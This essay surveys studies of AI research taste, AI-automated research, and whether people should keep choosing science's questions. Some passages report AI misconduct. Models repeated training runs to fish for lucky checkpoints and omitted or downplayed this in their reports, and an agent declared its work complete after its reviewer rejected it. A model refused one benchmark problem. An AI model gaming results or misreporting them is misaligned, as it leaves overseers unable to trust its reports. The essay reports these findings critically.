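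*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes idea generators trained to suit particular researchers. Before scoring an idea, the system rewrites it in neutral language so that persuasive wording doesn't raise its score. It also subtracts points for faults such as inventing gaps in the literature or having limited value even if the idea worked. But another AI model identifies the ideas of limited value, so part of the judgment of significance has only moved to a different model.

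### Asking researchers directly

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked researchers which proposals they preferred instead of using citations. Their test comes from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic and covers AI safety research, which aims to understand and reduce the risks of AI systems. Experiments often can't settle whether a project in this field was worth doing, because many of the risks concern systems that don't exist yet.

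Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had written in response to 45 questions. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and recorded their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

At first the researchers agreed about as often as chance would predict. When one preferred the first of two proposals, another did too 53 percent of the time. After the discussions, agreement between people who had not talked to each other rose to 68 percent, but only for judgments in which a researcher felt strongly confident. Agreement on the other judgments stayed near or below chance.

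Baig and colleagues therefore built the test from pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. This left 92 pairs, with that researcher's preference as the correct answer. Other researchers' scores matched it an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60 percent of the time. With so few pairs, each model's result could be off by about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 only narrowly beat chance and the other models didn't clearly beat chance.

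This comparison doesn't show that researchers have taste and models don't, because the researchers had talked to a colleague before settling on their scores, while each model worked alone. Before they talked, the researchers could barely predict one another either. The 77 percent estimate also leaves out pairs on which the other researchers' scores tied, whereas the models always had to choose. But the estimate often combines scores from two different people, which adds noise. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent.

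Some of the models' mistakes came from giving too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to focus on this. This may be easy to correct. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 points on 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question. On 74 pairs written for different questions, Fable 5 reached 69 percent. It also did better when it reasoned for longer.

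The researchers could also be wrong, and nobody carried out the proposals to check. If a model rejected a proposal because it foresaw that the experiment would fail, and the researcher missed the problem, the test would count the rejection as the model's mistake.

Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 23 percent of cases, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work. In 17 percent, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent, one didn't know about earlier research. They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently in only 21 percent. Much of what people call research taste therefore seems to be knowledge and careful reading, neither of which requires a system to have interests of its own. But researchers who weighed the criteria differently might still have disagreed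 however much they read.

GPT-5.4 predicted citations well, but newer models from the same company did badly on TASTE. One likely reason is that a citation count adds up many people's decisions, so individual quirks partly cancel out, while each answer in TASTE is one person's preference. The proposals also all came from the same model, so they probably resembled one another more than published papers do.

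### Learning from journals

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations take years to accumulate and depend on a journal's prestige and an author's connections. They trained models on editors' decisions instead. Experts in each of eight social sciences sorted journals into four tiers. Gong and colleagues reduced published articles to short pitches containing only the research question and its theoretical framing, then trained small models to name the tier of the journal that had accepted each article.

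In management research, they also gave 120 pitches to 48 journal editors and editorial board members. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

| Judge | Correct tier (%) |
|---|---|
| Eleven general AI models, average | 31.1 |
| Editors and board members, individual average | 36.2 |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6 |
| Best model trained on journal decisions | 59.2 |

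The majority vote covers only the 89 pitches on which the experts' votes didn't tie. In the other fields, the best trained models scored from 55 percent in public administration to 85.5 percent in psychology. The general models often rated pitches too highly, and six of the eleven never put a pitch in the lowest tier.

Gong and colleagues conclude that a field's publication record contains a collective taste that no individual editor could put into words. That may be so, but the comparison put the editors at a disadvantage. The models had been trained on 4,479 pitches labelled with the correct journal tier, and the editors had no such training. An editor might also correctly judge an idea mediocre and still get the tier wrong, because the article had reached a top journal thanks to excellent data that the pitch left out.

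The models may also have learned which topics each tier of journal tends to publish. Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models would then have done better than chance, but untrained models may lack that information. When the researchers drastically shortened the pitches in another test, the largest trained model still got 49.2 percent right, but a smaller one fell from 57.5 to 33.3 percent, so it had relied heavily on the wording.

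The trained models' confidence was a good guide to their accuracy. On the tenth of pitches where their confidence was highest, they averaged 94.6 percent accuracy. Gong and colleagues suggest letting such cases through quickly and leaving the uncertain ones to people. This would save editors a lot of time, but the pitches that went through fastest would probably be those most like what the journals had accepted before.

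### Whose taste?

Citations and journal decisions combine the preferences of people who disagree. To study raters individually, Gu and colleagues had two PhD researchers and three AI models rate the same 2,000 research ideas, then trained a separate model to predict each rater's ratings.

The model trained on the first researcher's ratings ordered pairs of ideas as that researcher did 77 percent of the time. A model trained on the second researcher's ratings matched the first researcher's order 75 percent of the time, but models trained on the AI raters matched it only 54 to 67 percent of the time. The results for the second researcher were similar. Models trained on one AI rater predicted the other AI raters 76 to 91 percent of the time. The AI raters therefore shared many preferences that the two people didn't. Two people are a very small sample, but the result is a reason not to treat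 agreement among several AI judges as evidence of what people want.

Fan and colleagues built a system to learn a quantum researcher's priorities from 15 choices, but most of its success came from what it had learned about researchers in general. On a measure of accuracy that gives more weight to confident choices, it scored 0.680 before it had learned anything about an individual and 0.693 after the 15 choices. With seven researchers and ten test pairs each, the gain amounts to about one pair in 70.

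### Could a machine be interested?

All these systems are meant to learn what people value. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, want to go further and define curiosity, surprise and interest in ways that apply to both people and machines, so that an AI system could pursue them. They mention AI agents that learn to play video games without seeing the score. The agents are rewarded for actions whose consequences they can't yet predict, and AI researchers call this reward "curiosity".

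One existing measure of surprise is how much an observation changes one's beliefs:

S = Σ P(h | d) × log₂ [ P(h | d) / P(h) ]

P(h) is the probability of a hypothesis h before seeing the data d, P(h | d) is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. If a coin is equally likely to land heads or tails, seeing it land heads gives 1 × log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. If a malaria vaccine was equally likely to work or fail, learning that it works also gives 1 bit, so the measure doesn't reflect the difference in importance between a coin toss and a vaccine trial. Krenn and Champion accept that such formulas miss much of what psychologists and philosophers mean by surprise.

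Psychologists usually say that something is interesting if it is new and complex but still seems possible to understand. Even if a machine could be interested in this sense, its interest wouldn't make it a better judge of what matters to people, just as an astronomer's passion for galaxies doesn't make her a better judge of what malaria patients need. The interest might help the machine search persistently within a subject that people had chosen. Krenn and Champion seem to have something like this in mind, since they expect people to keep setting the main directions of science and allocating its resources.

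*Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) describes SciMuse, a system that suggests collaborations between two scientists based on their recent papers. At the Max Planck Society, a large German research organisation, 110 group leaders rated how interesting they found 4,451 of its ideas, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.40 and the most common rating was 1, though a quarter of the ideas received a 4 or 5. In a smaller test, six group leaders gave similar ratings to ideas from GPT-4, GPT-5.2 and PhD students, who had ten minutes per idea.

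SciMuse generated some ideas from pairs of concepts that a model expected to become highly cited together, and others from random pairs. The group leaders rated the first kind slightly lower, at 2.35 compared with 2.45. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the assumption that what will be cited is what interests scientists. When GPT-4o was asked to predict the ratings, it ranked an idea that a scientist found highly interesting above one that she didn't about 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

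Gu and Krenn take a high interest rating to mean that an idea deserves further thought, not that the research is important. They point out that an idea can be important but obvious, or interesting but impractical. The group leaders also tended to prefer ideas closer to their own work. So even with a perfect model of their interest, a funder would not know what to pay for.

The philosopher Alessandra Buccella doubts that machines could take over science at all. In *Should We Expect AI to 'Do' Science?* (2026), Buccella argues that AI models depend on data that people prepared, and that a system such as AlphaFold only analyses existing information more efficiently. Buccella underestimates what these systems can do. AlphaFold predicted protein structures that nobody had determined, and Krenn and Champion describe more than a dozen AI designs for gravitational wave detectors that are, at least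 in theory, more sensitive than those designed by people. After six months of study, the researchers still couldn't explain the general idea behind the AI designs.

Buccella's other, better argument is that science has authority because it grows out of shared human goals, experiences and aspirations, and that fully automated science would be a caricature. If she is right, the standard of significance has to come from people. But a machine might still apply that standard well, just as Raz's Catholic expert can give good advice about rabbinical law.

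### When people change their minds

The expert in rabbinical law can rely on the law staying much the same, but people's views about which research matters change more often, sometimes because they learn a new fact. The discovery of the syphilis bacterium, for example, made seasonal studies of the disease pointless. A model that had learned only from earlier citations would have kept rating those studies highly until new citations accumulated, while a system instructed to help treat syphilis could have read about the discovery and concluded the same day that the seasonal studies no longer mattered.

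At other times the aims themselves change. Suppose patients persuade cancer researchers that relieving pain deserves as much effort as prolonging life. This change doesn't come from a new discovery about tumours, so a system still pursuing the old aim can't infer it from medical facts. Somebody has to tell the system, or it has to detect that people have begun to argue differently.

Gong and colleagues have some evidence on how learned standards age. They trained a model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles published after June 2025. It got 46.7 percent right, compared with 58.3 percent for the same model trained on recent articles. It also put about 50 percent too many pitches in the top tier, apparently because the best journals had become harder to get into. The older training set was about a quarter smaller, which may explain some of the difference. Tong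 and colleagues' judge did as well on papers from 2025 as on earlier ones, but researchers' tastes may not have changed much in one year.

Neither test covers a real change of mind, in which people come to value something they used to dismiss. Researchers could run a small test of this using the discussions behind TASTE. They could show a model someone's first scores and a transcript of the discussion, and ask it to predict the revised scores. If it succeeded, it would be able to follow people's reasons for changing their minds, at least when the change happens within an hour.

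A system that learns from a few recent choices can't easily distinguish a researcher's change of mind from a careless choice. When Fan and colleagues tested their system with a smaller AI model, its score rose to 0.648 after 13 choices, fell to 0.599 after the fourteenth and recovered only to 0.613 after the fifteenth. TIGER avoids such swings by fixing its model of a researcher's taste before it trains the idea generator, but then it can't follow changes in that taste until somebody collects new ratings.

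Kitcher's deliberators pose a harder problem, because they decide after learning the facts and hearing what others need. Citations and journal decisions mostly record what people wanted without having had such a discussion. The revised scores in TASTE are a little closer to his ideal, although the people who talked to each other were all specialists in the same field.

The records may also become less useful as AI systems choose more of the research. If a model recommends a topic and researchers follow its advice, the topic will attract papers and citations, and the model's prediction will look correct. A later model trained on those citations would learn the earlier model's choices along with people's. To find out whether people still agreed with the recommendations, funders would have to keep asking some people who had not seen them.

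## Can people choose the questions and leave the rest of research to AI?

Funders could keep asking people what they want to find out, and put the answers in an AI system's instructions. The system would then propose hypotheses, run experiments and interpret the results. Some people think this division of labour can't work, because deciding what matters is part of doing the research.

### The argument against dividing the work

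The argument goes like this:

1. Research requires constant choices among intermediate questions, such as which odd result to check and which hypothesis to test next.
2. These questions have derived significance, so a researcher can choose well only by judging how much each answer would help with something else that matters.
3. Judging derived significance is a way of judging significance.
4. So whoever does the research, whether a person or a machine, has to judge significance.

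The premises are plausible and the conclusion follows, but it doesn't show that people must give up choosing the source questions. A client can decide to have a house rather than a swimming pool and still let the builder decide each day which job matters most. The division of labour is threatened only if the system can't judge the intermediate questions without also deciding what people ought to want.

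People can sometimes leave the rest of research to AI if they state the question precisely. Suppose a system is looking for a malaria drug and has two candidates. One cures 95 percent of patients and costs $10 per person, and the other cures 90 percent and costs $1. If the funder asked for as many cures as possible from a budget of $1 million, the choice is a matter of fact that the system can settle by arithmetic, since the cheaper drug would cure 900,000 people and the other 95,000. If the funder asked for "the best treatment", the choice is partly a value judgment, because the system has to decide whether that means the best for each patient who gets it or the best for everyone who has malaria.

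People can therefore choose the source questions and leave an AI system to work out which smaller questions would help answer them, as long as they tell it how to handle the trade-offs it will meet. No funder can foresee all of these trade-offs, and the difficulty is greatest when nobody expected a result and someone has to decide whether to change course.

### What penicillin needed

In 1928 the bacteriologist Alexander Fleming was studying how colonies of staphylococcus bacteria vary in appearance. He came back from a holiday to find that mould had contaminated one of his dishes and that the bacteria near it were dissolving. The dish was spoiled for a study of colonies, but Fleming kept it, grew the mould and named its active substance penicillin.

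An AI system instructed only to describe the colonies would have had good reason to throw the dish away. With a list of other things people wanted, it could have worked out that a substance that kills staphylococci might help treat infected wounds, because treatments for those would have been on any such list in 1928. Seeing why the mould mattered required looking beyond the project's aim, but it didn't require inventing a new one.

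The system would also have had to decide whether to spend time on the mould. Suppose that finishing the colony study is worth 20, in arbitrary units, that a drug against infections is worth 10,000, and that the mould has a 1 in 200 chance of leading to one. Studying the mould is then worth 50, so it should come before the colony study. If the chance is only 1 in 1,000, the mould is worth 10 and the colony study should come first. A bacteriologist can estimate the chance, but the system would have to learn from people how much more they want the drug than the colony study, because studying bacteria wouldn't reveal that.

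Fleming knew what people wanted and still underestimated what he had found. He couldn't purify penicillin, which was unstable, and the title of his 1929 paper recommends it for isolating a species of bacteria in the laboratory. About ten years later, Ernst Chain and Howard Florey began studying it at Oxford. Chain later wrote that they had not had medical use in mind at the start. In May 1940 they gave eight mice a lethal infection and treated four. The treated mice lived, and the others were dead by the next morning. Penicillin was delayed mostly by a lack of chemistry and evidence, and an AI system better at both might have saved a decade without having any values of its own.

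Other surprises leave people unsure what they want. After Dolly the sheep was cloned, people had to decide whether anyone should try to clone a human being, and few had given it serious thought. An AI system could have predicted how opinion would settle, but it couldn't have found the answer in what people had asked for in 1995, before Dolly. So people can't choose the questions once and then wait for the results. The system has to tell them about surprises that affect anything they care about, and they have to be ready to change their instructions.

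AI systems don't yet deal well with surprises, even when the aim stays the same. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 25,000 runs by research agents in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of the runs and revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26 percent.

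### Choosing experiments when the problem is fixed

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results. Its test gives an AI model a fixed problem and measures how well the model designs and interprets experiments. The test has eight problems, all from AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model.

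The model being tested describes each experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and returns the results, so programming skill makes little difference. The experiments can use up to 40 hours on a single powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best human attempt became the standard for comparison.

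They measure taste by how little computing a researcher needs to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the experts' efficiency, so it would need about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took an expert 40. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 may have been only slightly more efficient than the experts or more than four times as efficient. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the eight problems, but the result hardly changes when everyone is compared on the other seven.

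The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only about every 15 months.

In these tests, an AI model judged better than the experts which intermediate questions were worth asking. These judgments didn't depend on why the problem mattered, because an experiment was worth running to the extent that it would help raise the score. This is good evidence that people can leave judgments of derived significance to AI when they can express what they want as a number.

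People often can't. Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four problems in which the model couldn't see its score or how it would be calculated. On these problems, the efficiency of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 times that of the experts to 0.54 times. The comparison is unfair to the model, since the experts had seen their scores, and with only four problems the drop could be due to chance. In almost every run, the models made up their own measure of progress by guessing what the hidden score rewarded. A system working for a funder with a vague goal would have to do something similar, and its guess could be wrong without anyone noticing.

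The test has other gaps, and Jaffe and Sherburn point out most of them. It doesn't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. The researchers chose problems that a program could score quickly and reliably, and frontier AI research uses far more than the test's one chip. The strongest human experts first measured how much their results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. The model Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance.

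The models also didn't invent anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI model classify 540 final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts didn't introduce new components either. About 72 percent of their submissions combined known components, 20 percent followed known recipes and 8 percent modified something. If this kind of research rarely requires invention, an AI system may not need to invent anything to do it well.

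### Open-ended research

AI systems have done worse with broader assignments. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked two models to invent a new way to further train language models. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) compare the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

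GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Even this gain seems to have come from methods it had already learned. Claude Fable 5's technique made no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by luck. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention its own repeats at all.

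The human method was probably in the training data of two newer models, but they still fell short of it. This suggests that carrying out the idea was difficult, as well as coming up with it. The standard was also high, since Epoch picked a published method known to work. Many human researchers with the same budget would probably have failed to match it. Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better than models from a year ago would have.

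In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested AI agents on something closer to ordinary academic work. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all of the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' own authors, who graded the results, rejected both.

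The agents also managed their resources badly. According to R&D World, one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the work again. GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and left about 100 hours unused. Before the experiment, two thirds of the co-authors surveyed said that a failure might be due to the software around the model. The team repeated one experiment with different software and a stronger version of Sol, and nearly every problem recurred. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study, lists creativity and judgment among the things the agents lacked. The researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly.

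Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models scored 65 percent on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models, including the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

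The models in these studies had trouble judging when the evidence was good enough and when to start again. Their mistakes didn't come from choosing the wrong question or task, because people had chosen it in every study. This supports the premise that research is full of such judgments, and a funder who hands the work to AI today gets poor judgments. But nothing about these mistakes suggests that a system would need aims of its own to avoid them, since a model that has identified a result as luck already has what it needs to leave it out of the report.

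### Can a model pick the best of its own ideas?

The models in these studies started from a problem they were given. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) let six models find their own problems. Each model read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team of several copies. The models ranked each set of five and predicted how each experiment would turn out. Fresh copies of two of the six models then carried out nearly all of the 415 proposals, including the lowest-ranked ones, and three AI auditors judged the results.

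The auditors and two AI judges of novelty rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. About two thirds of all the experiments built on the original paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5 percent opened a new direction. For one paper, the four larger models all began with the same experiment, both alone and as teams.

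The experiment a model ranked first was the auditors' favourite 38 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random pick from five. This is weak evidence of taste, because the experiment ranked first beat the one the model had written down first by only 3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 8 points worse to 15 points better. The two were the same experiment in nearly half of the cases. Models tended to write down obvious ideas first and then rank their ideas in roughly the order they had written them.

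Searching the literature and reading the paper's code didn't measurably improve their predictions either. A fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the descriptions of the experiments, predicted the outcomes about as well.

The study had no human comparison, and human researchers may also put their most obvious idea first and then favour it. The auditors were AI models too, so "valuable" here means valuable in their opinion. The models proposing ideas knew that every proposal would go ahead, so they had little reason to rank them carefully. Kanke suggests giving these models a limited budget to divide among their own ideas, and giving people the same budget for comparison.

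In early 2026, the companies that build these models didn't seem to let them choose research questions either. Kanke cites an assessment by the evaluation group METR of AI agents inside four leading AI companies, which found no evidence that any of the companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

### Is finding a problem a different kind of work?

Perhaps the models do well on fixed problems and badly on open ones because finding a problem takes a different ability from solving one. Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, call solving a well-specified problem the "easy problem" of science, though it may take years of engineering. The "hard problem" is coming up with the specification. A scientist has to decide which phenomena a theory should explain and which existing knowledge it has to respect before there is anything to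 optimise.

Their main example is the discovery of oxygen. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that metals lost a substance called phlogiston when heated, yet heated lead gained weight. Two centuries later, a computer program called STAHLp "discovered" oxygen from two statements, one about the composition of mercury and the other about the composition of the powder that forms on mercury when it is heated. The statements led to a contradiction, which the program removed by adding oxygen to one of them.

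Antoine Lavoisier had a much harder job than the program STAHLp, because most chemists in continental Europe didn't think air could take part in chemical reactions. They weighed the solids and liquids but rarely measured the surrounding air, so the weights seldom added up. Lavoisier had to count air as a chemical substance, build equipment to measure it, and choose which of many conflicting observations to trust. The programmers had made all of these decisions for STAHLp before they started it.

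Battleday and Gershman add that scientists often learn, while working on a solution, that they had the wrong problem, and then go back and change it. If Battleday and Gershman are right, a funder can't fully specify the problem in advance, and whoever does the research will have to reformulate it along the way.

But Lavoisier didn't have to change what anybody wanted to know. Chemists before and after him wanted to know what happens when things burn and metals are heated. He changed the concepts and measurements they used to find out, and the test of his changes was whether they explained more. This kind of problem-finding is therefore compatible with people choosing the source questions. It doesn't require authority over what is worth knowing, though it does require great scientific ability, which AI systems may or may not have yet.

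Bisht and colleagues go further and call choosing a problem "categorically different" from solving one. They say the choice combines theoretical importance, tractability, a community's needs, limited resources and a human need to understand the universe, and that people can't fully specify how. Their example is the search for a solid material to replace the liquid in lithium batteries. An AI system can propose materials that conduct ions well, but someone has to decide whether conductivity is the main obstacle now, or whether it matters more that the material lasts, can be manufactured or can be recycled.

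They also think that the drift towards subjects with plenty of data makes people's own choices worse, because researchers come to overlook what they can't measure. They call this the McNamara fallacy, after the American defence secretary known for running a war by statistics. Asking several AI models for ideas instead of one adds little variety. When Bisht and colleagues asked for ways to extend published papers on materials, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten hypotheses from ten different models to only 3.6.

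The items on their list differ in kind, however. Whether factories can make a material and whether conductivity is what limits today's batteries are questions of chemistry and cost. How much recycling matters compared with price is a question for the people who will use the batteries and live near the waste. An AI system could become very good at answering the first two questions, but those people would still have to answer the third. Bisht and colleagues don't rule out autonomous AI scientists. They would train such systems partly on public reviews of research proposals, which record how experts judge an idea before anyone knows the result.

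They accept that AI already works more autonomously in mathematics, where a program can check a proof within seconds. A mathematician who wants to know whether a conjecture is true can leave everything else to AI, because the conjecture defines exactly what would count as success.

### The case for keeping people in charge

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, and argue that people should still direct research. They hold that one indispensable aim of science is for people to understand the world, together and across generations, to serve human ends.

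They derive a two-part test for handing a task to AI. The first part, "human understanding", is that the scientific community must still be able to explain, defend and challenge the results without the AI, and must keep the skills to do so. The second, "human direction", is that accountable people must judge which questions matter and what the findings mean. The public and its institutions have authority over goals, priorities and uses, while researchers have authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretations.

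Heidari and Mohseni divide the work between people and AI within each stage of research, rather than having people pick the questions and AI do the rest. In their view, AI may suggest hypotheses, but a researcher should choose among them. It may also propose a method, but only researchers who understand the method should adopt it. They would delegate the most to AI in checking results, for example by having it verify a proof that people wrote.

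They consider the objection that an AI system with perfect knowledge of human values could choose the questions better than people do. They reply that even if an AI could predict an election with certainty, its prediction wouldn't replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They think choices about research priorities get their authority in the same way.

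Heidari and Mohseni cite Kitcher in support, but his ideal fits the analogy badly. A system that perfectly predicted what ideal deliberators would choose could produce well-ordered science without any actual deliberation. Heidari and Mohseni want real people to take part, which is closer to what Brown thinks Dewey would have wanted. They therefore can't rely on Kitcher's argument and have to defend participation as valuable in itself or as a safeguard.

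The analogy works best for large public decisions. People who lose an election have to obey the winner, so they need a reason to accept the result. People whose taxes fund research on one disease and not another are in a similar position. The analogy works less well for small choices, such as which of two enzymes to test. Heidari and Mohseni accept this and would let AI make many routine choices, provided that people set the standards and can overrule it.

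Nobody can see whether a researcher chose a question or just accepted the one an AI ranked first. Heidari and Mohseni therefore ask for three things that others can check: a named researcher should answer for each question, give her reasons for endorsing it, and have real authority to reject what the AI proposes. She might simply repeat the AI's reasons, but her colleagues can still question her about them, and they know whom to ask if the project turns out to be trivial.

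They answer four other objections:

- **Insisting on human-led research could cost lives.** They reply that doctors can use a treatment before anyone knows why it works, as they did with general anaesthesia for more than a century. Papers should label such results as verified but not yet understood. In an emergency, a democratic decision could suspend the requirement of understanding, but people would still direct the research.
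- **Scientists already rely on experts they can't check.** A human expert understands the matter, so others can question her and hold her responsible. If only an AI understands it, the community doesn't.
- **AI systems might join the scientific community.** Their understanding still wouldn't give people any. If AI systems could one day answer for their claims as scientists do, the wider community would have to decide whether to share the direction of research with them.
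- **Science loses understanding all the time.** Few researchers can do by hand what their statistical software does. In the past, though, the knowledge usually moved to other people, such as the toolmakers, and AI can take over a task without anyone keeping it.

In their reply about lives, Heidari and Mohseni admit that money spent on explaining a treatment that works cannot be spent on finding another. Patients waiting for the other treatment may well disagree about how to spend it, and by Heidari and Mohseni's own standard, those patients should have a say.

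In practice, people also can't sensibly change their questions after a surprising result unless they understand it. A funder who knew only that an AI had filed a report on contaminated dishes would have had no reason to ask for a drug.

### Does judging significance take lasting goals?

Bisht and colleagues point out that the right objective can change during an investigation, even though an AI system that works on a problem for years seems to need a goal that lasts as long. They want AI scientists to keep a permanent record of their beliefs and objectives and update it as results come in. If a material does well in a simulation but then conducts ions badly in the laboratory, a system with a fixed target might drop it, when it would learn more by finding out what was wrong with the simulation.

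But the goals could belong to the project rather than the system. The people running a malaria programme could keep a document that lists their goals and how much each matters to them, and change it when they change their minds. A system could consult it before every judgment without wanting anything itself, as the officer of the astronomy fund consults the founder's will.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a system that might suit this arrangement. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict but would have no goals and take no actions. One part would generate theories about the world from data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. Bengio and his colleagues wanted a safer alternative to AI agents, which might pursue aims that conflict with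 people's.

Such a system could estimate derived significance, because that can be expressed as a question about probabilities. A funder could ask how likely an effective drug against infections is within ten years if a laboratory studies the mould, and how likely it is otherwise. If the answers are 3 percent and 1 percent, the study adds two percentage points. She could ask the same about every other project she might fund. She would rely on the system for all of the science, but decide for herself how much each outcome is worth and choose projects accordingly.

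The funder has to say what she wants the information for. Bisht and colleagues suggest choosing experiments by how much information they are likely to yield, but that wouldn't be enough on its own, because a well-designed count of the letter "e" would yield plenty.

She also has to know what to ask. Nobody in 1928 would have thought to ask whether a mould could cure infections, and a system that only answers questions might never have mentioned it. She could get round this by asking the system after every experiment whether the result changes the chances of getting anything on a list of things people want. That would reveal the mould's value, but it would miss surprises relevant only to things people haven't yet thought of wanting.

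The greater difficulty is the number of choices, because a laboratory that runs hundreds of experiments a week can't wait for a person to compare probabilities before each one. The obvious solution is a short program that has the system rate the possible experiments and then runs the highest-rated one. The system still only answers questions, but it and the program together form an agent that selects and carries out research towards a goal. The funder could let this agent run within a narrow task, such as adjusting the dose of one drug, and require it to stop before moving to a different question, but somebody would have to decide in advance what counts as a different question.

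## Can human deliberation keep up with AI-accelerated research?

If people are to choose the questions, they need time to learn about and discuss them. Some organisations already have patients or citizens set research priorities, and their records show how long this takes.

### How long people take to set priorities

The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative, brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on the most important unanswered questions about a health condition, usually ten. The Alliance's *Setting up a Priority Setting Partnership* says the aim is to make funders aware of what matters to the people who will use the research.

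*What Matters Most* (De Silva, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian partnership on cancer in children and adolescents that began in March 2024 and held its final workshop in June 2025.

| Stage | People taking part | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| First survey | 229 | 602 |
| Merging similar questions | Steering group of 24 | 49 |
| Second survey | 474 | 19 |
| One-day workshop | 27 | 10 |

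The merging alone took 18 meetings. The team then searched the literature to make sure that nobody had already answered the 49 questions.

Other partnerships have been similar. According to *Ethics and health research priority setting*, they typically cut a list of 60 to 70 questions to 20 or 30 and then to ten, and the last step is a workshop of 12 to 30 people. The steering group behind *Research priorities for progressive pulmonary fibrosis in the UK* met 11 times over two years.

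After almost ten years, the James Lind Alliance (JLA) had completed 31 partnerships and had 23 under way. At ten priorities each, the 31 partnerships produced about 310 questions, or roughly 31 a year. The JLA has grown since then, but *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships* reports a central staff of only 2.5 full-time posts, so the JLA could probably run many more partnerships at once with more funding. That would produce more lists, but each list would not be finished much faster.

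The organisers of a conference on sickle cell disease shortened the process of setting research priorities from over a year to a day. Twenty-eight delegates raised questions, grouped them and voted as if dividing a research fund. *Sickle cell disease*, which describes the workshop, names cost and time as the drawbacks of the full process. But the organisers consulted only patients, while the full process gives clinicians an equal say.

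In 2015 the public, universities and companies submitted about 11,700 questions to the Dutch National Research Agenda. Juries of experts and the organisers merged them into 140 before the end of the year.

### How much research there is to steer

Researchers post papers on the preprint server arXiv before peer review. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests for staff and volunteer moderators. From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, as a stopgap while it works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

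A rejected paper still counts towards arXiv's submission limit, according to 闻乐 (2026), who also reports that submissions in arXiv's AI category have grown more than sixfold since 2024. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit. Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

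These figures are only a rough sign of how many choices researchers make about what to study. One decision to build a telescope can lead to hundreds of papers, while someone who tries five ideas and drops them all may publish nothing. Some of the growth also comes from authors splitting one study into several thin papers. A more direct sign is that 68 percent of the scientists in OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, though the report is about scientists' use of ChatGPT and may not reflect scientists in general.

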